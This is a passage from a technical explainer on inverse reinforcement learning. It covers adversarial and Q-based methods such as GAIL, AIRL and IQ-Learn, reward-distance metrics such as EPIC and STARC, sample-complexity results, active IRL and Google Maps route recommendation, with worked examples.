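Exact matching isn't useful with limited data, because most states and actions never occur in the recordings and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore put a penalty $\psi$ on the cost, and showed that IRL followed by reinforcement learning then solves

$$\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the policy's causal entropy and $\psi^*$, which follows from the choice of penalty, measures the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies. If the penalty only allows weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, $\psi^*$ is the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng minimised. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, it gives Syed and Schapire's game.

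Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any negative cost, and for which a classifier can measure the mismatch. They called the resulting algorithm generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), after generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the second network is the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner instead of the demonstrator. Training alternates between two steps:

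1. Run the learner's policy, and update the discriminator to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's.
2. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, using $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost and limiting how far the policy can move in one step.

With equal amounts of data from the learner and the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. If the learner brakes at a junction three times as often as the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.75 and the cost of braking there is −0.29. If it brakes a third as often, $D$ is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39, which encourages the learner to brake more. The policy update also accounts for later costs, so the learner can learn to return to states that the demonstrator visited, for which behavioural cloning gives no training signal.

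### Few demonstrations, many trials

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on simulated robots. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, and each recording had about 50 steps. Some of the scores were:

| Simulated task | Recordings | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Four-legged ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
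| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Arm reaching for a point | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning to learn to walk or hop. But on the reaching task, with only four demonstrations, its basic version did worse than random actions, while behavioural cloning did reasonably well.

GAIL needs few recordings, but it also needs a lot of practice in the simulator. Its humanoid trained for 75 million steps, compared with about 4,000 steps of demonstration in the smallest dataset. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this was about as much interaction as it took to train the demonstrator from the true reward. That is acceptable when simulation is fast, but a physical robot could not practise for that long.

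### Does GAIL count as inverse reinforcement learning?

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can't tell them apart. It outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the cost is −0.69 everywhere, and a new agent trained on this constant cost would learn nothing about the task. Earlier in training, the costs are useful, but they show only how the current learner differs from the demonstrator. For example, a cost might discourage braking only because this learner brakes more than the demonstrator.

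GAIL therefore isn't an IRL method if IRL is defined as inferring a reward function, although its derivation starts from IRL. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL as a way to bypass the IRL step.

The analysis also shows a limit of any method that evaluates a reward only by matching frequencies. The comparison sums $c(s,a)(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a))$ over states and actions. If neither the learner nor the demonstrator takes an action in a state, both frequencies are zero, so its cost doesn't affect the sum. For example, if the demonstrator never drives along a mountain road, a cost of 50 and a cost of 5,000 may both keep the learner off it and produce an equally good match. An agent that learned the wrong cost could make a bad choice when every other road is closed.

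### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest with a discriminator but gave the discriminator a structure from which they could extract a reward. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), it estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}$$

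Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm knows, so only $f$ has to be learned. The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$. On average, this is $f$ plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, which now requires $\exp f$ to equal $\pi$, so $f(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$. Unlike GAIL's constant cost, this reward reproduces the behaviour. But it is also the trivial estimator, so in the two-button world an agent trained on it would still favour the wrong button after the swap.

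Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. $h$ is meant to capture the shaping, so that $g$ contains only the reward. Since $g$ depends only on the state, it cannot reward an agent for pressing a particular button.

The two-button world shows how this works. At the end of training, $f$ has to equal the log-probability of each press by the softmax agent, which is −0.69 in B because the agent presses each button there half the time. This gives three equations:

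$$\begin{aligned}
\text{button 1 in A:}\quad & g(A)+0.9h(B)-h(A)=-0.24\\
\text{button 2 in A:}\quad & g(A)+0.9h(A)-h(A)=-1.55\\
\text{either button in B:}\quad & g(B)+0.9h(B)-h(B)=-0.69
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that $h(B)$ is about 1.5 higher than $h(A)$. Subtracting the second from the third then shows that $g(B)$ is 1 higher than $g(A)$, which is the true difference in reward. An agent trained on $g$ would switch to button 2 after the swap.

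Fu and colleagues proved that this works in general, with $g$ equal to the true reward and $h$ equal to the demonstrator's value function, each up to a constant. The proof has several conditions:

- Each action has only one possible result.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- A chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step. The two-button world passes, because the agent can reach both A and B from A. A strict routine of home at night and office by day fails, because home leads only to the office and the office only to home.

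The result also describes the end point of training, and doesn't guarantee that two networks working against each other will reach it.

### The ant with two disabled legs

The simplest test of AIRL used random MDPs with 16 states, only one of which gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when the reward it learned could depend only on the state, and an agent trained on that reward acted optimally after the researchers changed the dynamics. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and the agent did only slightly better than chance under the new dynamics.

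A harder test used a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run forwards. The researchers inferred a reward from the demonstrations, disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs, then trained a new policy on that reward. They also tested an adversarial version of guided cost learning and a policy transferred unchanged from GAIL.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 315.5 |
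| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, although no demonstration had shown this gait. With the other learned rewards or GAIL's policy, it didn't move forwards at all.

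This is some of the clearest evidence that an inferred reward can remain useful when a copied policy fails. However, the ant scored only about two-fifths as much with the inferred reward as with the true one. The test also suited the method, because the goal of moving forwards is almost the same for both bodies and depends mostly on which states the ant reaches.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. One would expect this gap if part of the true reward depends on the action, for example through a penalty for effort. An engineer using AIRL therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward depends on actions, and the demonstrations may not provide enough information to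 tell.

### Learning values instead of rewards

GAIL and AIRL both train two sets of networks against each other, which can be unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest by learning a single function, the soft action value $Q(s,a)$. Given $Q$, the formulas of maximum causal entropy IRL supply the soft value $V$ and the policy $\pi$, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

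$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma E[V(s')]$$

Earlier methods choose a reward and then need a lot of computation to find $Q$. IQ-Learn instead chooses $Q$ and subtracts the discounted soft value of the next state to get the reward. In the two-button world, for example, the agent's soft $Q$ for pressing button 1 in A is 15.24, and the soft value of B is 16.93. The reward for that press is therefore 15.24 − 0.9 × 16.93, which is 0 after rounding.

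The training objective raises the rewards that $Q$ implies for the demonstrator's actions and lowers the value of the starting states. This favours a $Q$ under which the demonstrator does about as well as anyone could. The objective also penalises large rewards. With finitely many states and actions, it has a single best solution and no other local maxima, but this isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

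IQ-Learn can also run offline, using only the recordings. With one common choice of penalty, the objective is then

$$\min_Q\;-E\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}E\big[r(s,a)^2\big]$$

where both averages are over the recorded steps, $\pi$ and $r$ come from $Q$ as before, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term on its own is behavioural cloning, because it makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The second uses the recorded next states to prefer a $Q$ that implies small rewards. So in this form, IRL amounts to cloning with an extra condition that links each state to the next.

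IQ-Learn came close to the demonstrator's performance on all five simulated robots, using a single demonstration for each and access to the simulator. On the humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. These were strong results for 2021, but they measure imitation. On the hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, which is encouraging, though a high correlation in the original environment doesn't show that the reward would still work if the dynamics changed. Garg and colleagues say that their rewards depend on the dynamics and don't transfer easily. The penalty makes the answer unique by favoring small rewards, but nothing about the demonstrator implies that the true reward is small.

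### Replacing the penalty with an anchor

Economists solve this part of the problem with anchor actions. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, combined that idea with learning $Q$ directly, in an algorithm called GLADIUS. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the method as a combination of two restrictions on $Q$, one from the demonstrator's choices and one from the anchor's Bellman equation. The objective has the form

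$$\min_Q\;-E\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]+\kappa\,E\Big[\big(Q(s,a_s)-r(s,a_s)-\gamma E[V(s')]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, $r(s,a_s)$ is its known reward, and $\kappa$ is a weight. The first term is behavioural cloning again. The second is the squared Bellman error of the anchor action, and it replaces IQ-Learn's preference for small rewards with an assumption about one particular reward. As in IQ-Learn, the other rewards follow from $Q$ by subtraction, with no MDP to solve in an inner loop.

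The squared Bellman error is hard to estimate from recordings because the average over next states is inside the square. A recording shows only one next state at a time, and the algorithm cannot use that one in place of the average. For the commuter who turns on to the ring road, the correct $Q$ is −15.8, and the next value is −10 on a clear day and −20 in a jam. With single outcomes, the target is −14 on clear days, which are four in five, and −23 on days with a jam. The correct $Q$ therefore has an average squared error of about 13, although its Bellman error is zero. An algorithm that minimised this average could lower it by making jams look less bad than they are, because that would bring the two targets closer together.

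GLADIUS corrects for this with a second network that predicts the average next value, which is −12 in the example. The average squared error of this prediction measures how much of the original error is due to chance. It is 16, or about 13 after discounting, and subtracting the discounted amount leaves the correct $Q$ with an error of zero. The two networks again push the objective in opposite directions, but the second has an ordinary prediction task with a right answer, which is easier than adversarial training.

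Kang and colleagues bound the remaining error in $Q$, separating the error from stopping training early from the error due to limited data. They say they know of no earlier algorithm guaranteed to reach the best solution to a problem that includes this Bellman error. Their guarantee is conditional and concerns how well the algorithm solves the stated problem. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, more data and longer training will bring the estimate closer to a wrong answer.

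The anchor also has to appear in the data. If an economist used engine replacement as the anchor for Harold Zurcher's buses, the records would contain no replacements for nearly new buses. The network would have to extrapolate from older buses, so the reward it inferred for running a new bus would depend partly on how it generalises.

### When a reward is worth inferring

Neural IRL may imitate better than behavioural cloning from the same recordings, and it may also provide a reward that works elsewhere. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) clarified the first possible advantage by studying the objective behind both maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL. It proved that this objective is equivalent to cloning, even on a limited set of recordings, when the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of a set of policies. Each such reward has a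 soft value of zero in every state, so the IRL objective reduces to the probability of the recorded actions.

The theorem suggests that knowing or simulating the dynamics isn't enough to beat cloning. The advantage has to come from the policies that the candidate rewards rule out. A reward with only three weights rules out almost every policy for a large town, so a few trips can reveal a lot. A neural network that can represent any reward rules out far fewer, so the penalties have to narrow the set of policies, as hand-picked features used to.

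The experiments from 2016 to 2021 are weaker evidence about what an engineer should choose today. Ho and Ermon's cloned policies had two hidden layers of 100 units, so their poor results on the humanoid are weak evidence of how larger cloned models would perform, or diffusion policies, which imitate a demonstrator by refining random noise into an action. If demonstrations are plentiful and the robot will work in the setting where people recorded them, cloning is the simpler choice because it requires neither a simulator nor training two networks against each other.

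The second advantage doesn't depend on imitating better than cloning does. On the ordinary ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, and AIRL's advantage appeared only after the ant lost the use of two legs. A larger cloned model would face the same difficulty unless it was trained on recordings of similar bodies. Inferring a reward is therefore most worthwhile when an engineer expects the dynamics to change, can retrain the agent afterwards, and has good reason to think the goal will stay the same.

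## How is a recovered reward judged, and how much data does it take?

Researchers judge a recovered reward by whether an agent trained on it does well in the demonstrator's environment, whether such an agent does well in a new environment, and whether the reward is close to the true one. A reward can meet one of these standards and fail another, and the amount of data needed depends on the standard.

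### When the standards disagree

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. A bad reward can pass this test. In an example similar to the paper's, a user likes tea best, then coffee, then cola, but a robot has learned to prefer tea, then cola, then coffee. As long as there is tea, the robot brings it and the error goes unnoticed. When the tea runs out, the robot brings cola, the drink the user likes least.

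The rollout method can also underrate a good reward, because the training algorithm may not find a good policy for it. For example, the 34% success rate of the controller retrained to pour almonds doesn't show whether the learned cost or the training caused the failures.

Comparing the two rewards number by number is no better. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A tiny reward and its negative are almost the same numerically, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Checking the learned reward on held-out examples isn't enough either, because an agent that optimises the reward will seek out situations unlike those in the test set.

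### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that requires no training. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',U,Y) - R(s,U,Y) - \gamma R(X,U,Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are random states and $U$ is a random action, drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The terms added by shaping $R$ with a potential cancel, so every shaped version of a reward has the same standard version. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards' standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the rewards' scale, because correlation doesn't. This distance is a pseudometric, which, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition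 Sparsity* (2025) explains, can put two different rewards at distance 0. That suits rewards that differ only in harmless ways.

In the two-button world, the true reward is 1 for each step in B. One form of the shaped reward deducts 0.9 whenever a step ends in A, and the other deducts 0.9 whenever the agent presses button 2 in A. If all states and actions are equally likely, the standard version of the true reward is 0.45 for a step that ends in B and −0.45 for a step that ends in A. The first shaped form has the same standard version, so its distance from the true reward is 0, while the second is at a distance of 0.48.

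To get this result, EPIC also compares the rewards on transitions that cannot happen, such as a move from B to A. Wulfe and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward may be inaccurate on transitions absent from its training data. Their distance, DARD, uses the actual dynamics to avoid most impossible transitions.

STARC distances also use the dynamics. One way to compute the distance between two rewards is to pick any policy $\pi$, replace each reward's value at every state and action with the average of $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s)$ over next states $s'$, scale each result to length 1, and measure the Euclidean distance between them. This distance runs from 0 to 2.

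| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC, original wiring | STARC, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 for ending a step in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 for pressing button 2 in A | 0.48 | 0 | 2 |

Penalising the button is harmless under the original wiring but as wrong as possible after the swap. STARC gives the right result for whichever environment the researcher specifies, while EPIC gives a single figure that indicates a problem in some environment.

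Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the overall size of $R$. $K$ is large if the best policies often make transitions that the researcher's chosen set rarely includes. The bound holds even for dynamics that nobody has tried, but it can be very loose. In the two-button world $K$ is 8, and a distance of 0.48 gives a bound of more than 400, although an agent there can never lose more than 9.

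Skalse and colleagues criticise the bound for covering only optimal policies, and they show that EPIC gives no bound on the worst-case loss as they define it. STARC distances bound that loss from above and below, and any other distance that does so must agree with them up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can bound the loss from below in every environment, because every policy does equally well where actions have no effect. This is compatible with the STARC result because a STARC distance applies to one known environment.

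All these distances require a true reward to compare with, which researchers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption about the demonstrator, because they could all make the same mistake.

### The whole feasible set as the target

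Since demonstrations in one environment don't determine the reward, some theorists try to estimate the entire set of feasible rewards. This set is unique, so it makes sense to study how quickly an estimate approaches it. An estimate is good if every reward in it is close to one in the true set, and every reward in the true set is close to one in the estimate. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with two studies of this approach, in 2021 and 2023. In these studies, the observer must also estimate the dynamics and wants rewards that transfer to new dynamics.

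Mistakes about the dynamics can lead to serious mistakes about the reward. In the two-button world, an observer who has the wiring backwards would also rank the two states' rewards backwards.

This work assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the observer has several demonstrators and knows an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each one falls short of the best policy. A reward $r$ is then feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

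$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;\text{ for every } s,a$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $d_k$ is demonstrator $k$'s occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. The right-hand condition ensures that $v$ is at least the best achievable value, so the left-hand condition limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of that best value. Both conditions are linear, and adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

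Suppose a route has two shortcuts, and one driver knows only the northern one while another knows only the southern one. The main road has a reward of 0 and each shortcut has a true reward of 1, so each driver falls short of the best possible total by 1. The observer knows that neither driver falls short by more than 1, and that the shortcuts' rewards are non-negative and sum to 2. If the northern shortcut had a reward of 1.5 and the southern 0.5, the second driver would fall short by 1.5, which exceeds the limit. Only rewards of 1 and 1 keep both drivers within the limit, so the observer finds the exact reward although neither driver is optimal.

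Pooling the recordings and applying maximum entropy IRL would give a different answer. With 20 drivers and 20 shortcuts, 19 drivers ignore each shortcut, so the method would assign every shortcut a reward 2.94 lower than the main road's.

Kim and colleagues proved that the error is small in either of two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and has a small declared shortfall. In the second, the demonstrators together cover enough of the task that any badly wrong reward would make at least one of them exceed its declared shortfall. The researchers also constructed examples where maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for the researchers' own method becomes arbitrarily small.

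They tested the second situation on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The true best policy's shortfall under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. The model scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than the 50% that a constant score would get.

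The method's weakness is that an observer may not know the limits $\epsilon_k$. Limits that are too tight exclude the true reward, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits, which exclude very little, and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Even with correct limits, the set contains the constant reward, so they choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad.

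### How the error falls with more demonstrations

Bounds on sample size are easiest to compare by how quickly the error shrinks. Earlier results for IRL with $n$ trajectories gave errors proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so a tenfold improvement took 100 times as much data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved this to $1/n$, for which ten times as much is enough. They assume a task of fixed length, a softmax model of the demonstrator, and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and once $n$ is large enough,

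$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

plus a term that shrinks with $1/n^2$. The vector $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights and $\theta_\star$ the weights that unlimited data would give. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the weights, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The effective dimension $d_\star$ compares how much the demonstrator's feature totals vary with how much they reveal. If the model is correct and actions have certain results, $d_\star$ is simply $\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the randomness of the softmax policy. In that case no estimator can do much better, since for any estimator there are weights for which the error is at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$ with a probability of one half or more.

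The matrix $H$ matters for interpreting the result. For the driver who took the motorway on 80 of 100 trips, the estimated weight was 1.39, with a typical error of 0.25. For a driver who takes the motorway 99% of the time, the true weight is 4.6 and the typical error from 100 trips is about 1.0. Predictions of the second driver's route are still excellent, because changing the weight from 4.6 to 5.6 hardly changes the behaviour. The theorem therefore guarantees good imitation, but an accurate reward only in the directions that affect behaviour in the demonstrator's environment. Behaviour in a new environment may depend on the other directions.

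Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't require that the demonstrator fit the model exactly or that every state appear in the recordings. They report no experiments, and they leave open whether any algorithm can be both fast to run and as accurate as possible when actions have random results.

Zhao, Wang and Bai, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), noted that theory for IRL lagged behind theory for ordinary reinforcement learning, even for the basic case of a fixed set of demonstrations. The answer to their title's question depends on whether the goal is to imitate the demonstrator or to recover the true reward. IRL can be easier when the goal is imitation. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational demonstrator needs to visit each state only once to reveal the best policy, whereas an ordinary learner has to find good actions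 by trial and error. But even unlimited data from one environment isn't enough to recover the true reward, which an ordinary learner receives directly.

### An average reward for new settings

Lazzati and Metelli found simple formulas for the reward centroid, their weighted average of the feasible rewards. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to the action the demonstrator took in each visited state and 0 to the others. For a softmax demonstrator, it is $\log\pi(a|s)$.

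That last formula is the trivial estimator again, and an agent that plans with either centroid keeps pressing button 1 after the swap. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they reversed the arrow keys on a 10 by 10 grid, the resulting agent tried to replay the demonstrator's key presses, much like a policy designed to mimic them. They didn't test whether the agent achieved the demonstrator's goal. Their average is reasonable if the observer has no idea whether the demonstrator cares about actions or outcomes, but most observers of a commuter have some idea and would do better to choose weights that reflect it.

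The centroid is at least cheap to estimate, since it needs only recordings and no model of the dynamics. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, the estimate is exact with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of trajectories satisfies

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(S_E/\delta)}{p_{\min}}$$

where $S_E$ is the number of states the demonstrator can reach and $p_{\min}$ is the chance that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. In a town with 1,000 junctions, if the rarest appears on one trip in 100, about 990 trips are enough for 95% confidence. For a softmax demonstrator the observer has to estimate probabilities, and the sufficient number becomes

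$$N\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\log^2(4SA/\delta)}{p_{\min}\,\epsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any reward, and $\pi_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of any action. With three roads out of each junction, an error of 0.5 and a $\pi_{\min}$ of 0.1, this comes to nearly 10 million trips. Both figures are guarantees for the worst case, and real data may need far fewer.

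### Choosing which states to see demonstrated

A commuter's ordinary trips provide little information about junctions the commuter rarely uses. In active IRL, the learner requests demonstrations in the situations where they would be most informative. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish between learning the reward itself, as a biologist studying mice in a maze wants to do, and learning a reliable policy, which is what an engineer wants. Once a route is known to be worse than the alternative, the engineer doesn't need to know how much worse it is, but the biologist may still want to find out.

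PAC-EIG, a method for engineers, is designed to find a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ it falls short of the best policy by less than $\epsilon$. It keeps a Bayesian posterior over rewards and labels each of the current policy's choices as correct, approximately correct or wrong under each plausible reward. The next demonstration then begins from the starting state expected to reveal the most about these labels. Reward-EIG, a companion method for biologists, maximises the expected information gained about the reward itself.

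Bajgar and colleagues proved that the expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4h\,A^2(A-1)^3 S}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\alpha(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the demonstrator's reliability, as in Bayesian IRL, and $h$ is the initial uncertainty about the labels, which is at most $\ln 3\cdot SA(A-1)$. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect demonstrator. It is a proof that the method eventually succeeds, and a poor guide to how long it takes. For the two-button world with $\alpha=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 155,000 demonstrations.

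In their experiments, the method needed far fewer queries. On a 10 by 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached a policy with no shortfall within 50 queries. The unweighted version did about as well as Reward-EIG and an older heuristic called ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from the weighting. On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods.

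The clearest failure came from a heuristic that requests demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. One test grid contained a jail that the agent could never leave. Every action there is equally useless, so a softmax demonstrator picks one at random. The heuristic therefore kept requesting demonstrations in the jail and learned nothing. Both of Bajgar and colleagues' methods found the best policy within ten queries in all 16 versions of this test.

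### Choosing the environment

A second environment can remove ambiguity about the reward that the first leaves. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. This is practical when changing the environment costs less than hiring a demonstrator, as when a robotics laboratory can vary an object's weight or friction.

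To find the directions in which the reward is still uncertain, the method adds up the matrices $H$ from the environments the learner has already used. It then chooses the environment whose behaviour depends most on those directions. The early estimates are too rough to guide this choice, so the learner starts by taking the environments in turn.

Villin and colleagues assume a softmax demonstrator and a reward built from known features. After $n$ rounds of $m$ trajectories each, the learned policy's shortfall in the worst available environment is at most of the order of

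$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ counts the independent directions of the reward that at least one of the environments can reveal. The guarantee requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that $m$ is not too large. If the learner simply kept taking turns, their analysis would put the number of environments in place of $d_U$, which is worse when many environments reveal the same thing. For an environment outside the set, a further error remains if its best policy depends on directions that no available environment reveals, and more data cannot remove it.

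In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 trajectories to match the performance that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. This result came from a variant that skips the warm-up, which the method's guarantees don't cover. The full method caught up with the variant after about 60 trajectories. The learner often chose unsolvable mazes, where the demonstrator wandered at random because it couldn't reach any goal. This showed the learner that no non-goal square was better than another.

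Villin and colleagues also took rewards learned from 100 trajectories and measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. These are the results, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set:

| Method | Environments all differ about equally | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
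| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the middle column comes from using several environments, and choosing them carefully adds little. Careful choice matters more when the environments differ unevenly. The last two rows give reason for caution about the usual argument for IRL, because the inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy when all the demonstrations came from one environment. The worlds were simulated and had only 20 states. The demonstrators followed the softmax model exactly, so an incorrect model of the demonstrator can't explain the worse transfer.

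## What is inverse reinforcement learning used for?

Engineers use IRL to build systems that perform a task, economists and marketing researchers use it to forecast behaviour, and neuroscientists and clinical researchers use it to explain behaviour. Inferring the true reward matters least for performing a task and most for explaining behaviour, where the reward is the finding.

### Recommending routes in Google Maps

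The taxi study covered only Pittsburgh. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and the actions are the turns from one stretch to the next. The reward for each move is zero or negative and depends on features such as expected travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The demonstrations were trips users took over two weeks, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for evaluation.

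The researchers compared the learned reward with two simpler rules. One recommends the fastest route, and the other adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A recommendation counts as correct only if it matches the driver's whole route. Worldwide, the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of trips, the hand-tuned rule for 42.8% and IRL for 49.6%. The 16% improvement that the paper reports is IRL's gain relative to the hand-tuned rule. For mopeds and scooters the improvement was 24%, but the researchers had no worldwide data for them and tested only in selected cities.

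The results for driving in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

| Route recommended by | Exact matches | Average overlap with the driver's route |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| IRL, separate number for every stretch of road | 49.3% | 71.0% |
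| IRL, neural network plus separate numbers | 50.3% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain came from giving each stretch of road its own number, which is also why the model has 360 million parameters. Some of these numbers have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned rule sent people on a long detour, while IRL learned a bonus for the gated stretch that cancelled the error. This bonus is useful for recommending routes, but a transport planner who read it as a preference for gates would be wrong. The model also has no learned numbers for roads that haven't been built yet.

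The comparison is also limited because the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect what the app had already recommended. A match shows that the reward predicts what these users do, but Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will include some things that are not true preferences.

Google learned a reward instead of a policy because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies would need an entry for every combination of junction, turn and destination. The reward for a stretch of road is the same for every destination, so the system can compute all the rewards once, store them in a database, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

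### Shortening the planning

Training is the harder part because the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL spreads out from the destination one stretch of road per step. A junction has no usable value until the calculation reaches it, so a long trip takes many steps.

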